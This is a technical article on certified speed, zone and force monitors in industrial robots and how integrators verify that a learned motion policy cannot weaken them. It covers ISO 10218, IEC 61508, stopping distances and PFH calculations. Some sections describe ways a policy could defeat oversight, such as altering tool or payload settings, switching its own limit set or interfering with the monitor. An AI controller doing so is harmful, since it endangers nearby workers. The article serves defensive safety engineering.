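# Certified speed and zone limits as an envelope around planned or learned robot motion

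## What a safety monitor does and why learned motion raises a new question

An industrial robot is a programmable arm, most often with six joints, that welds, paints, sorts or carries things in a workplace closed to the public. The arms are fast and strong. *Taming the robot* (Kock, Bredahl and colleagues, 2006) describes robots that carry loads of up to 600 kg. Traditionally, a fence keeps people out, and an electrical contact shuts the robot down when anyone opens the gate.

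Many current robots also have a safety monitor inside the controller. It measures how the arm is actually moving, compares the measurement with limits an engineer set beforehand, and stops the arm if it passes one of them. The permitted envelope is the set of positions, speeds and (where the robot can monitor them) forces that the monitor allows.

The monitor does this regardless of which software chooses the motion. For a long time that software, the motion generator, was nearly always a fixed program. It can now also be a motion planner, which computes a new path for each task, or a learned policy, which is a function, trained on data or by trial and error, that turns observations such as camera images into motion commands. How much freedom the monitor allows these newer motion generators is a practical question for the integrator, the company that builds a bare robot into a working installation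 and is responsible for its safety.

### Two controllers in one cabinet

A robot controller has a standard part and a safety part. The standard part reads the program, works out how each joint must turn and drives the motors. The safety part supervises that motion. Schneider Electric's *LXM62FS*, the documentation of a safety module for industrial motor drives, describes the same division. The standard controller and the drive produce the movement, and the safety functions monitor it without controlling it.

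Engineers have long needed this division because they cannot count on the controller to keep the arm within bounds. Kock and colleagues, who worked for the robot maker ABB, explained that European and North American rules require designers to anticipate even an unlikely malfunction of the controller's hardware or software. The usual safeguard was a set of mechanical cams on the robot's axes that tripped position switches. ABB's SafeMove replaced them with a separate safety-rated computer in the controller cabinet. This computer reads the same motor sensors that motion control uses, checks the signals for plausibility, calculates the arm's position with its own model of the mechanics, and halts the robot if the result is out of bounds. ABB's *Functional safety and SafeMove2* (2020) describes a later version in which two processors make the calculation in parallel and compare the actual position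 with the reference position.

A modern monitor can supervise more than speed and position. *Safety-rated Monitoring Function*, a manual page from the Korean manufacturer Doosan Robotics, lists limits on the angle, speed and torque of each joint, on the position, orientation, speed and force of the tool, and on the momentum and mechanical power of the whole robot. All of these limits apply to physical quantities of the arm rather than to the purpose of its motion.

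### One speed violation, from encoder to standstill

Suppose an integrator has set a tool speed limit of 250 mm per second and the motion generator commands 400. If the safety part only monitors speed, the standard controller executes the command and the motors speed up. Encoders on the motors measure the joint angles. From successive readings and the arm's geometry, the safety processors calculate the speed of the tool centre point, a reference point that the integrator defines on the tool. As soon as the calculated speed exceeds 250, the monitor starts a stop. On the controllers described in Epson's *Explanation of Robot Controller Safety Functions*, a violation triggers an emergency stop and "safe torque off", in which a relay opens and cuts power to the motors.

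Detecting a fault and stopping the arm take time. Universal Robots (2018) gave maximum emergency stopping times for an older generation of its arms of about 300 milliseconds for the smallest model and 400 for the two larger ones. In the worst case, if all joint monitoring failed at once while the arm was at full speed, the system would cut power only after 524 milliseconds, and the arm could need 1,250 milliseconds to come to rest. An arm that brakes evenly from one metre per second over 400 milliseconds travels 20 cm before it stops.

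The arm may therefore not stop exactly at the limit. Doosan Robotics warns that its safety limit triggers the stop, and that the robot's final position may not match the configured value. ABB likewise tells integrators that braking starts after the tool has violated a zone, so they may have to add a stopping distance. The *Safety Functions Table* in Universal Robots' user manual describes an earlier response. For most limits, the arm slows or starts to stop before it crosses them, with stated tolerances such as 50 mm per second on tool speed and 40 mm on tool position. An integrator has to know whether the robot responds before or after crossing a limit before choosing the limit's value.

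### Safety functions and kinds of stop

A safety function is a control function whose failure could immediately increase risk. The speed limit in the example and the emergency stop circuit are both safety functions. Because people depend on these functions, each has a required reliability. ISO 13849-1, the general standard for safety-related control systems, grades this reliability as a performance level (PL) from a, the lowest, to e. Each level corresponds to a range of PFH, the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. Universal Robots gives PL d and a PFH below 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ for each of its safety functions, or less than one dangerous failure in about five and a half million hours. The PFH measures how often the safety function itself fails, not whether 250 mm per second was the right limit or how often the motion generator will reach it.

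Until recently, the robot standards required PL d for almost every safety function. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article last updated in September 2026, the 2025 editions instead assign a default level to each function, and a designer must carry out a fuller risk assessment to depart from it. The default is PL d for supervising reduced speed, which may be at most 250 mm per second, and PL c for an emergency stop.

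That last figure makes sense once you distinguish two kinds of stop that people often treat as one. A person triggers an emergency stop by pressing a button. A protective stop happens automatically, for instance when someone steps through a light curtain or the arm exceeds a limit, and its default is PL d. The protective stop presumably carries the higher requirement because it has to work when nobody has noticed the danger. Universal Robots tells its customers not to use the emergency stop for safeguarding at all, since it depends on somebody acting.

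A second classification, from the electrical standard IEC 60204-1, concerns how the arm comes to rest.

| Stop category | What happens | Power to the drives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off at once and the arm stops without controlled deceleration | Off immediately |
| 1 | The controller brings the arm to rest in a controlled way | Off after standstill |
| 2 | The controller brings the arm to rest in a controlled way | Stays on |

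Emergency stops must be category 0 or 1. Category 2 suits interruptions after which work should resume quickly, because the robot keeps its place on the trajectory. It requires monitored standstill, a function that checks that the powered arm stays where it is. On Doosan's robots, a joint that turns by more than a set angle during such a stop loses its motor power. Kock and colleagues pointed out in 2006 that monitored standstill could let a worker walk up and load a part into the gripper without anyone shutting the robot down.

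Speed and separation monitoring (SSM) and power and force limiting (PFL) are two further ways for people and a moving robot to share a space. Under SSM, sensors track where people are, and the robot slows or stops so that a protective distance always remains. The standard's formula for that distance includes the stopping time. Under PFL, contact may happen but is kept below injury thresholds. IBF Solutions distinguishes between a clamped hand, which cannot get away, and an upper arm that the robot merely pushes, which can. The standard limits both pressure, which matters most for sharp edges, and force, which matters for broad surfaces.

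According to DGUV, the umbrella body of the German accident insurers, a robot used for PFL usually needs safe monitoring of force or torque, of speed, and of position. Speed is included because a force limit only protects if the robot can stop in time, given the system's reaction time.

### The robot and the application

The relevant standard is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization reissued in two parts in February 2025. How the requirements are divided between the two parts matters a good deal for learned motion.

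Part 1 covers the robot as it leaves the factory. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* treats it as an incomplete machine, since an arm with no tool and no job has no complete set of hazards to assess. This is where the monitoring functions appear:

- Speed limit monitoring supervises how fast the robot moves.
- Software-based limiting confines where it may go, in place of mechanical stops.
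- Monitored standstill supervises a powered robot at rest.
- Stopping time limiting and stopping distance limiting keep the robot in a state from which it can still halt within a set time or distance. On Universal Robots' arms this means lowering the speed when a stop would otherwise take too long.

Part 1 has separate clauses for SSM and PFL as capabilities for work alongside people. A manufacturer can build and certify all of these without knowing how the buyer will use the arm.

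ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) covers robot applications, which integrators build from robots. Both parts define a robot application in nearly the same words, as a machine that comprises the robot with its tool, the workpieces, the task program, and the surrounding machinery and equipment. The first change from the 2011 edition listed in Part 2's foreword is the emphasis on the application, expressly including the program. The introduction adds that the risks vary with the robot's safety functions, installation and programs, among other things. An arm that is harmless with a foam pad in its gripper can injure someone if it holds a knife, so only an application can be collaborative, and neither part uses the term "collaborative robot".

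If the definition includes the task program in the machine that the integrator assessed, then replacing that program with a learned policy is a relevant change to the machine, even if every certified limit stays the same. The definition alone does not settle how much of the assessment the integrator must repeat.

The wording also has legal weight in Europe. IBF Solutions reports that on 7 September 2026 the Official Journal of the European Union listed both parts as harmonised standards under the Machinery Directive. A manufacturer or integrator who applies them is now presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standards cover.

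### Three kinds of motion generator

An engineer can watch the motion of a fixed program before releasing it. The engineer writes a sequence of positions and speeds and runs it in simulation, then slowly on the real arm, then at full speed. Given the same inputs, the arm follows the same path every cycle, within small tolerances. Programs can branch on sensor signals, but an engineer can usually list the branches and test them. The engineer can also adjust the limits and the program to fit each other. For certain joint moves that exceed the tool speed limit, ABB's manual suggests either raising the limit or adding intermediate positions to the program, and after that change the violation does not recur.

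A motion planner takes a start, a goal and a model of the obstacles, and searches for a path that touches none of them. The path may be new every time, and planners that search by random sampling can return different paths for the same request, so engineers cannot watch every path in advance. They can, however, read and test the rules the algorithm follows. Planners also usually produce the whole path before the arm moves, so other software can check it against the limits and reject it. The main remaining uncertainty is the obstacle model, because the planner will not avoid a person whom the model leaves out.

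A learned policy typically outputs only the next movement, or a short burst of movements, before it reads its sensors again, so there is no complete path to check in advance. Its behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical weights, which no engineer wrote and nobody can read like a program. Its inputs may be camera images, which are too varied to list in full, and a change of lighting or an unfamiliar object can alter the output in ways that earlier trials did not reveal. Testing therefore covers only a sample of its behaviour, though possibly a large one. There is also no obvious counterpart to ABB's extra intermediate position. An engineer can retrain a policy that keeps hitting the speed limit, but retraining may change what it does in other situations.

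### The question and two simple answers

How far does a certified monitor make it acceptable to let a planner or a learned policy choose the robot's motion? There are two short answers, each with a reasonable argument behind it.

One view is that the monitor makes the motion generator irrelevant to safety. The best argument for this is the reasoning behind the monitor itself. If regulators already required designers to assume that the ordinary controller might malfunction, safety never depended on the program being right, and a policy that issues a bad command is no worse than a malfunctioning controller. Suppliers describe their products similarly. In Automation World's *More Skilled, More Ubiquitous & More Safe*, Jenny Shern, general manager of the robotics supplier NexCOBOT, outlines a layered design in which AI perceives, plans and decides, a real-time layer turns the decisions into smooth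 motion, and functional safety operates independently and intervenes when conditions become unsafe. Shern has a commercial interest in such systems, but the architecture is sensible.

A monitor enforces only the limits people thought to set, usually with a particular job in mind. Kock and colleagues gave the example of a robot that cuts with an ultra-high-pressure water jet. If the arm points the jet sideways instead of down while the water is on, it can injure someone without moving fast or leaving its zone. A monitor can catch this by checking the tool's orientation, but only if the integrator foresaw the danger and turned that function on. Some hazards are outside the robot's monitoring altogether. Universal Robots' *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces* warns that the company's safety system does not protect the end effector (the gripper or other tool) or monitor whether it is working.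 A policy that opens the gripper at the wrong moment can drop a heavy part without breaking any limit.

The monitor may also have to act more often when motion is learned. The article that insisted on anticipating malfunctions observed that robots perform repetitive, pre-programmed tasks and "generally make no mistakes", so the monitor was needed only for rare events. A learned policy might run into its limits many times in a shift, and most of those stops could be nuisance stops, in which nobody would have been harmed anyway. Such stops reduce production, and they can become dangerous if they lead people to disable the monitor. Kock and colleagues attributed most accidents with machine installations to safety equipment that someone had disabled, often to save time.

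Rejecting every unverified policy would be too strict. The argument for doing so is that safety engineering rests on showing in advance what a machine will do, and nobody can show this for a learned policy. But safety rules have never required proof that the standard part of a controller is free of faults, only protection that holds if it fails. Suppose an arm works behind a solid enclosure with an interlocked gate. A learned policy may move the arm erratically and wreck the workpiece and the tool, but nobody gets hurt as long as the enclosure can contain anything the arm throws and the gate stops the arm before a person can reach it. The argument is much harder to dismiss when there is no enclosure and a person works within the arm's reach, because the limits must then provide the protection that the walls did.

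## Checking that the monitor is independent of the motion generator

The speed and zone limits protect a person within reach of a robot arm only if the learned policy driving the arm cannot weaken them. Independence means that no fault in the motion generator, and no command it can send, can disable the safety monitor, change its limits or corrupt its measurements. Commands are a greater concern with a policy than with a fixed program, which will never change the tool settings if the engineer leaves that command out, whereas a policy with access to the command might issue it in a situation nobody tried.

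The monitor's certificate does not cover the equipment the integrator adds later: a computer to run the policy, a network cable, cameras, a gripper, and software that turns the policy's output into robot commands. Any of these can open a new path to the monitor, so the integrator has to check the finished installation for such paths.

### What the standards require

The general standard for electronic safety systems in all industries is IEC 61508, whose current edition is IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010). It treats the ordinary control system as a possible source of danger, and a designer may leave that system without a safety assessment only on certain conditions. Omron's *Do Control Systems That Place Demands On A Safety-Related System Have To...* summarises them:

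- The designer allows for a dangerous failure rate above 10⁻⁵ per hour, the highest rate the standard accepts for a safety system.
- The designer demonstrates that the control system achieves whatever rate the design allows for.
- The designer determines all reasonably foreseeable dangerous failure modes of the control system.
- The control system is separate from and independent of every safety-related system.

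These conditions come from clause 7.5.2.4 of Part 1, as numbered in the older text that Omron summarises. The overall safety requirements are still in 7.5.2 in the 2010 edition, so an assessor should look there for the current wording.

A rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour is one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about 17 years for a robot that runs 6,000 hours a year. The designer of an unassessed controller cannot claim a lower rate, however good the controller's record. A clean test record therefore does not justify using a less reliable monitor with a learned policy. A million test hours without a dangerous command would support a rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour at 95% confidence, provided the tests resembled real use, but the designer would still have to assume 10⁻⁵.

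The clause sets no maximum failure rate, so a policy that runs into the speed limit every day can comply, as long as the designer counts those events and the monitor can cope with them. Listing the failure modes is harder, because nobody can read them off a network's weights. The designer can instead list them from the interface, assuming that the policy may send any command the interface accepts, in any order and at the worst moment. That list is short if the interface accepts only target joint speeds, but it is long, and includes changes to the robot's own settings, if the policy's computer can send anything in the robot's programming language.

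The separation must also hold against causes that affect both the monitor and the motion generator. Engineers distinguish random hardware failures, such as a worn-out component, from systematic failures, which come from a mistake in design, software or configuration. A systematic fault is present in every copy of the product and takes effect whenever the triggering conditions arise. In a common-cause failure, a single event defeats two things meant to back each other up. Part 5 of the IEC standard illustrates how one cause can affect elements of both the control system and the safety system. For example, an overheated cabinet could make the controller misbehave and also stop the monitor that should catch the misbehavior.

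Under the standard, designers calculate the effect of random hardware failures but deal with systematic faults mainly through prescribed techniques. The draft third edition of Part 2, which IEC (2025) circulated for a vote, has separate requirements for avoiding systematic faults during development and for controlling those that remain. An annex covers common-cause analysis, in which the designer traces how a failure can spread through the architecture and works through a list of possible initiating causes. According to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*, the third edition should appear in early 2027, so for now the 2010 text applies.

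ISO 13849-1, the machinery standard behind the performance levels, sorts safety systems into categories by architecture. Robot makers have mostly used category 3, in which a single fault cannot cause the loss of the safety function, according to Universal Robots' *Safety FAQ*. These systems usually have two channels that check each other. To limit failures that could disable both channels at once, the designer must score at least 65 out of 100 points on a checklist of measures such as physical separation and diverse technology. The standard also forbids programmers to mix ordinary and safety signals in a way that degrades the safety signal.

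A new robot may have only one safety channel. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), an interview with two product specialists at the automation supplier, described what the draft of the current robot standard accepted. Besides PL d with category 3, the draft allowed safety integrity level (SIL) 2, on IEC's scale of reliability grades, with either tolerance of one hardware fault or a PFH below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷. The last option needs no second channel, and Markus Winter of KEBA asked whether single-channel safety systems would now come to robotics. On a single-channel robot, one fault could disable the monitor, so it matters more whether the hardware running the policy can cause that fault.

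### Encoders

If the standard part and the safety part read the same motor encoders, as they do in ABB's controllers, a wrong reading can cause errors in both. The standard part then moves the arm to the wrong place, while the safety part calculates that the arm is where it should be.

A policy can make an encoder's readings wrong by wearing out the mechanics around it, even though it cannot write to the encoder directly. If the policy makes the arm reverse direction many times a second or repeatedly bump into fixtures, it loads couplings, gears and cables in ways that a smooth program does not. If a coupling then slips between the encoder and the joint, the encoder reports a plausible angle that no longer matches the arm's. Plausibility checks readily catch a lost signal or an impossible jump, but a small constant offset is harder to detect without a second sensor on the joint side.

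To test the checks, the integrator can follow the manufacturer's procedure for interrupting one encoder signal during slow motion and confirm that the arm stops. To find slippage, the integrator sends the arm to a reference posture and measures the tool against a fixed mark in the cell. This measurement is worth repeating after the policy's first week of work and after every collision. The integrator can also measure the tool's speed externally, for example with a high-speed camera, and compare it with the speed the monitor calculates. The integrator should also confirm that the policy cannot start the routine that resets a joint's zero position, since a reset would shift every later measurement.

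### Processors

The process industry has long been bringing control and safety systems closer together. The 61508 Association (2023), a British industry group, describes a range of arrangements for chemical plants and similar sites. The oldest kept the two systems entirely separate. Later ones share a network, then an engineering workstation, and in a few cases the logic solver itself, which may still contain separate and diverse processors for safety. Independent certification is available for all of these designs. Sharing a cabinet therefore does not in itself disqualify a design, but the more the two systems share, the more the integrator relies on the manufacturer's internal separation between them.

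On Universal Robots' older generation of robots, pressing the emergency stop starts a separate 524-millisecond timer in each of the safety controller's microprocessors, according to the company's 2018 documentation. Each microprocessor cuts the drive power when its timer runs out, even if the ordinary controller has hung and never brakes the arm.

The policy should run on a separate computer, or at least on a processor that has no part in the safety function. Under IEC 61508, software that shares a processor with a safety function counts as safety-related unless the designer can show that it cannot interfere. A policy could interfere by using up memory or processor time, or by heating the cabinet.

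To test the monitor's independence, the integrator makes sure nobody is in the cell, then overloads the computer running the policy, kills the policy's process in mid-motion, cuts the computer's power and sends the robot nonsensical values such as infinite speeds. After each fault, the integrator makes the arm exceed a limit and checks that it still stops within the same time as before.

In Omron's undated white paper *Can Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Robot Systems Manage the Functional Safety Parts?*, Atsushi Oshiro and Josep Plassa argue against putting a learned component inside the monitor, for example to recognise people. They observe that engineers detect faults by comparing two redundant channels, and that an AI system may give different outputs for the same input, so a mismatch no longer proves a fault. However, a network with fixed weights can give identical outputs if its designers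 remove the sources of randomness. Two identical copies would then also give the same wrong answers, so comparing them would reveal broken hardware but not bad training.

The other argument, which is harder to answer, is that functional safety assumes a constant failure rate during operation, whereas a learned system's error rate changes when its inputs drift away from the training data. Any measured rate at which a policy requires the monitor to intervene is therefore less reliable too, because new parts or different lighting may change it overnight.

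The draft third edition of IEC 61508 is somewhat more open to AI. Under the Part 1 scope published by BSI, the British standards body, the standard applies to one class of AI software outright and to another only with additional requirements from a companion specification. A third class appears only in a note, which states that safety integrity levels (SILs) can apply to the hardware running any of the three. A supplier might therefore advertise a SIL-rated computer for running policies, but the rating would describe how reliably the computer executes a policy, not whether the policy is safe.

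### Communications

Safety signals often travel along the same cables as ordinary data. The 2025 draft of IEC 61508 distinguishes two ways to protect them. In a white channel, the designer develops the whole communication path to the safety standard. In a black channel, the designer treats the path as untrustworthy, and safety-rated devices at both ends detect corrupted, lost, repeated or late messages. If the computer running the policy floods a black channel with camera data, these devices should time out and stop the robot, which interrupts production without endangering anyone. The integrator can check this by deliberately flooding the network and by unplugging cables while the arm moves.

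Commands that arrive intact at the wrong time are more dangerous. In its *Safety Notice* (2026), dated 24 March, Universal Robots told customers that some communication services kept running when the user interface showed them as disabled. Some of these services also accepted remote motion commands while a person was controlling the arm by hand from the teach pendant, when they should have rejected all of them, so the arm could move unexpectedly beside that person. The fault affected software versions 5.17.0 to 5.25.0, and version 5.25.1 corrects it.

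The company had found the fault in internal testing, had no reports of it from the field and judged the probability of harm to be low, partly because several things had to coincide. These included a user opening network ports that are closed by default and an external party connecting to a running service. An installation in which an external computer streams a policy's commands to the arm may meet both conditions every working day. The manufacturer's estimate is for its customers in general and may not hold for these installations.

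The integrator can test for this fault by putting the robot in manual mode, with everyone out of reach, while the policy's computer keeps sending motion commands. The arm must not move. The test is worth repeating after each software update, since earlier versions did not have this fault. The controller's ports are also worth scanning from outside instead of relying on the screen. Part 1 of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* now has separate clauses on cybersecurity and on the communications of safety functions. Its list of safety functions also includes "single-point-of-control", which should ensure that only one source can command the arm at a time.

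### Tool and payload settings

The monitor calculates tool speed using a setting that places the tool centre point relative to the end of the arm. Suppose the tool tip is 300 mm from the axis of the last joint, but the setting puts it at 100 mm. If only that joint turns, at 2.5 radians per second, the monitor calculates 250 mm per second and accepts the motion. The tip actually moves at 750 mm per second, so the limit is three times too loose even though the processors and encoders are working correctly.

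The payload setting, which describes the mass attached to the arm, similarly affects the force estimate. A monitor that infers contact force from joint torques has to subtract the torque needed to carry the load. If the setting is wrong by 2 kg, the estimate can be off by about 20 newtons.

A policy can cause such errors without sending a forbidden command. Many programs update the payload setting after the gripper closes on a part. If a policy controls when the robot grips and what it picks up, it indirectly determines when the setting changes and whether the new value is right. The robot might miss the part, pick up two at once or pick up an object that nobody weighed. On some robots the program's tool setting is separate from the monitor's, but on others a program command may affect both, so the integrator has to find out which applies.

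To find out, the integrator tries to change both settings by every route, including the program, the remote interface and the pendant, and after each attempt reads back the values the monitor uses. If a route works, the integrator should either block the policy from using it or set the limits for the worst tool and load the policy could produce. For force limits, it also helps to enter a wrong payload deliberately and measure the contact force with a gauge to see how much payload error the limit can tolerate.

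### Commands and inputs that select a limit set

Many monitors hold more than one set of limits. A robot may run fast while a light curtain reports an empty cell and slow down when somebody enters. Whatever selects the active set affects safety as much as the limits themselves.

On Universal Robots' arms, the stricter "reduced" settings take effect when the arm comes close to a plane that the integrator has defined, or when an external input goes low. A broken wire also makes the input low and so selects the stricter settings. According to the current Universal Robots manual, reduced mode sets the parameters of safety functions and is not itself a safety function. The reliability of the selection therefore depends on what drives the input. A safety-rated scanner makes it as reliable as the scanner and its wiring, but if the integrator has connected the input to an ordinary output that the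 policy can switch, the policy can select which limits apply to it.

A newer function on the same robots lets inputs switch a safety plane on and off. When both inputs are high, the arm may pass freely. When they go low, the robot stops before the plane if it has enough distance left. Otherwise it passes the plane but still stops within its configured stopping time and distance. An external switch to reduced settings takes up to 500 milliseconds, during which an arm moving at one metre per second can travel half a metre. A badly timed switch can therefore leave a person briefly unprotected even though every part works as specified. A fixed program can avoid such moments, but for a policy the integrator has to assume that, when the switch happens, the arm is moving in the worst direction as fast as the old limits allow.

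The integrator starts on paper, listing every input, command and position that changes a limit and tracing each one to its source. The integrator must remove any source that the policy can influence, unless it can only make the limits stricter. Aviation's standard for run-time assurance makes a comparable distinction between assured and unassured data. On the robot, the integrator then disconnects each wire that selects a set of limits, one at a time, and checks that the stricter set takes over. The integrator also triggers the switch to the stricter set at full speed to measure how far the arm travels.

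### What a PFH of 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ means

The monitor's own reliability figure, such as the PFH of less than 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ on Universal Robots' arms, is meaningful only once independence holds. That figure is best read as an upper bound, because the company notes in its safety function table that it updated the values to allow more design flexibility for its supply chain, presumably so that it can substitute components without revising the figure.

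For a robot that runs 6,000 hours a year, the ceiling works out as follows:

1.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour × 6,000 hours = 0.00108 dangerous failures per year

That is about one dangerous failure of a given function in 926 robot-years, so a factory with 100 such robots could expect one in about nine years. If the function relies on external equipment, the integrator must add that equipment's PFH. For example, a scanner with a PFH of 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ would raise the total to 2.8 × 10⁻⁷, or one dangerous failure in about 595 robot-years.

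The figure covers only the safety function, which for the force limit means stopping the arm when it presses too hard against something. The arm then "backs off" to where it was before the force exceeded the limit, which could release a trapped hand. According to the table, the standard controller performs this movement, and it is not part of the safety function. An integrator can therefore claim PL d for stopping the arm but not for releasing the hand. If the standard controller has failed, the person may stay trapped until somebody frees them, and the risk assessment has to provide for that. The integrator should also trigger a force stop against a test object while the policy keeps sending commands, to check that the commands do not interfere with the back-off.

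A failed monitor causes no harm until the motion generator exceeds the limit. If a dangerous failure stays hidden until a yearly test, in which someone deliberately drives the arm past the limit to see whether it stops, then a failure at a random time stays hidden for half a year on average. If the motion generator exceeds the limit once in ten years, it has about a one in twenty chance of doing so during that half-year. The rate of hazardous events, meaning violations that the monitor fails to stop, is then the monitor's dangerous failure rate of 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour divided by 20, or about 9 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.

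For any frequency of demands, if they arrive at random, the rate is:

hazardous event rate = PFH × [1 − (1 − e^(−DT)) / (DT)]

D is the number of demands per year, and T is the number of years between tests. The expression in square brackets is the probability that a demand arrives before the test reveals the failure.

| How often the limit is challenged | Probability of a demand before the failure is found | Hazardous events per hour |
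|---|---|---|
| Once in ten years | 5% | 9 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Once a year | 37% | 7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Once a month | 92% | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Once a day | 99.7% | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ |

Replacing a program that almost never exceeds its limits with a policy that does so daily makes the hazardous event rate about twenty times higher. More frequent violations barely raise the rate further, because nearly every monitor failure already coincides with a demand, and hazardous events cannot outnumber monitor failures. Nobody can guarantee a policy's error rate, but if the integrator assumes constant demands and accepts a hazardous event rate of 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, the safety argument no longer depends on how often the policy exceeds its limits.

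The ceiling holds only if somebody notices the first violation that the monitor fails to stop. If a policy exceeds the limit every day in a cell where people come and go, perhaps nobody would. The arm could exceed the limit about 180 times on average before the yearly test revealed the fault, and a person might be in the cell any of those times. The standard controller can help by logging each time the measured speed exceeds the limit and raising an alarm if no stop follows. The integrator cannot claim a performance level for such a log, but each violation then tests the monitor, and a fault could be found within a day.

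Even then, the PFH calculation covers only failures of a correctly designed and configured monitor. It estimates the hourly rate of random failures, so it excludes design faults such as the one behind the 2026 safety notice, which was in every affected robot from the moment its owner installed the software. It also excludes hazards that no function monitors and limits that are wrong. Universal Robots warns that safety parameters other than those the risk assessment calls for can leave hazards in place.

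## Setting speed and zone limits when the path is not known in advance

A monitor that works perfectly gives no protection if its limits are too loose. For a fixed program, the integrator can derive the limits from the path the arm will follow. A planner or a learned policy has no such path, so the limits have to be right for every motion they allow. The integrator works them out in this order:

1. Identify who can be where around the robot.
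2. Choose the space the robot may occupy.
3. Find the longest stopping time and distance within that space.
4. Derive the speed limit from the distance available.
5. Add tolerances and allow for the parts of the robot that the monitor does not check.
6. Validate the settings on the real robot.

The order is the same for every motion generator, but step 3 is much harder for a policy than for a program.

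### Who can be where

The people to consider include the operator, cleaners, maintenance staff and anyone who takes a short cut past the cell. For each person, the integrator notes how close they can get, from which direction, and which part of the body arrives first.

The assumed walking speed of 1.6 m per second comes from ISO 13855, the standard on positioning safeguards. The standard does not cover running, jumping or falling (ISO, 2024), so a cell where people might run needs a barrier or a higher assumed speed. Designers must also consider whether someone could already be standing between the safeguard and the danger, where a light curtain would not detect them.

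People also lean over detection fields and crawl under them. DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026) covers cameras and laser scanners that monitor a volume around a machine. It allows 1.2 m for a person who bends over a horizontal field with an outstretched arm. If the lower edge of a field is more than 200 mm above the floor, the risk assessment has to consider access underneath. DGUV's studies also found that cautious operators kept extra distance from the field, while others took the quickest route and accepted triggering it if little production was lost.

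Recordings of where people go can help an integrator choose among layouts that all satisfy the separation formula, but they cannot show that a rarely visited spot will stay empty. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026) installed a camera in two working cells and logged operators' positions over several shifts. The operators spent most of their time in a compact area in front of the fixture. For one cell, the method gave a proposed protective distance of 1.435 m, down from 1.744 m. The smaller field still had to satisfy the separation formula for a person walking at full speed, and a safety engineer had to review it.

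### The space the robot may occupy

The robot standard distinguishes the maximum space, which is everything the moving parts can reach, from the restricted space, which is what remains once the integrator has set limits. The operating space is the smaller part that the arm uses while it runs its program. With a fixed program, the arm may never go near the edge of the restricted space, so a badly placed edge may do no harm for years. A policy has no fixed operating space, so the integrator has to assume that the arm will eventually use the whole restricted space, including corners the task does not need. The integrator should draw the boundary close around the task. Where a person could be squeezed between the arm and a wall or post, the boundary also has to leave a gap, and Part 2 of the standard refers to ISO 13854 for its size.

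The arm may need space beyond the boundary to stop. *Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing* describes a way to calculate the volume that the arm, the tool and any attached part could sweep if a stop began at a given moment. This volume depends on how far the arm has moved along its trajectory, so it can be small at any one time. If the trajectory is unknown, the integrator has to combine the volumes for all possible motions. A simple way to do this is to extend the whole restricted space on every side by the longest stopping distance.

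### Finding the worst stop

For a fixed program, the integrator can measure stopping directly. The integrator runs the program at full speed with the real tool and the heaviest part, triggers stops at many points along the path, and uses the longest stop to set the limits.

A robot controlled by a policy may be in any pose when it has to stop, moving in any direction and carrying any part it can lift, so the integrator cannot test every case. Ten positions for each of six joints make a million poses. Testing these at one a minute would take nearly two years, even at a single speed and payload.

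The integrator therefore has to work out which conditions are likely to produce the longest stop. Stopping usually takes longer at higher speed, with a heavier load and with the arm stretched out. It also takes longer when the arm is moving downwards, because the brakes have to work against gravity. Tests should concentrate on combinations of these extremes. Manufacturers' stopping tables help, but they typically cover one joint at a time, and a policy can move all six joints at once.

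An upper bound on the combined motion comes from adding the joints' contributions:

stopping distance ≤ r₁φ₁ + r₂φ₂ + … + r₆φ₆

Here φ is the largest angle, in radians, that a joint turns after the stop signal, and r is the greatest possible distance from that joint's axis to any part of the arm, tool or workpiece. Suppose the three large joints turn by up to 0.10, 0.08 and 0.06 radians, with distances of 1.3, 1.3 and 0.9 m. They contribute 0.13, 0.10 and 0.05 m, or about 0.29 m in total, and the wrist joints add a little more. The arm will normally travel less, because the joints rarely all move the same point in the same direction. But the bound holds for every path, provided the integrator measured each angle under the worst load.

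The bound also relies on brakes that stop the arm without help from the policy, so retraining the policy does not change the brakes. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a walking robot whose stopping time instead depends on its balancing policy and on where it is in its stride. The study could bound the separation distance only by using the worst stopping time measured, and retraining the balancing policy could change that time.

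A published stopping time may also apply only to a robot without faults. But Universal Robots' figure of 1,250 milliseconds for its older arms assumes that all joint monitoring has failed. A person walks 2 m in that time. The risk assessment has to state which failures the distance is meant to cover.

### Limiting the stop instead of searching for it

Stopping time limiting and stopping distance limiting remove much of this work. They slow the arm whenever it could not otherwise stop within a set time or distance. The integrator sets these limits to, say, 0.3 seconds and 0.25 m and uses them in the distance calculation instead of searching for the worst pose. While the functions are working, no command from the policy can make the arm exceed either limit when it stops.

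This is probably the most useful of the certified functions for learned motion, but the robot has to predict its stopping behaviour from the payload and tool settings. If the arm carries 8 kg and the payload is set to 3 kg, it may take longer to stop than the limit allows. Worn brakes can have the same effect, so the integrator still has to measure some of the worst stops.

### The protective distance, term by term

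Under SSM, the stopping figures go into a formula for the distance that must remain between a person and the robot. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 gave it six terms, which *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* reproduces:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

- **S_h** is how far the person moves towards the robot during the reaction time and the stopping time together.
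- **S_r** is how far the robot moves during the reaction time, before it begins to brake.
- **S_s** is how far the robot moves while braking.
- **C** is the intrusion distance, meaning how far part of a body can enter the detection field before the sensor responds.
- **Z_d** is the uncertainty in the person's measured position.
- **Z_r** is the uncertainty in the robot's position.

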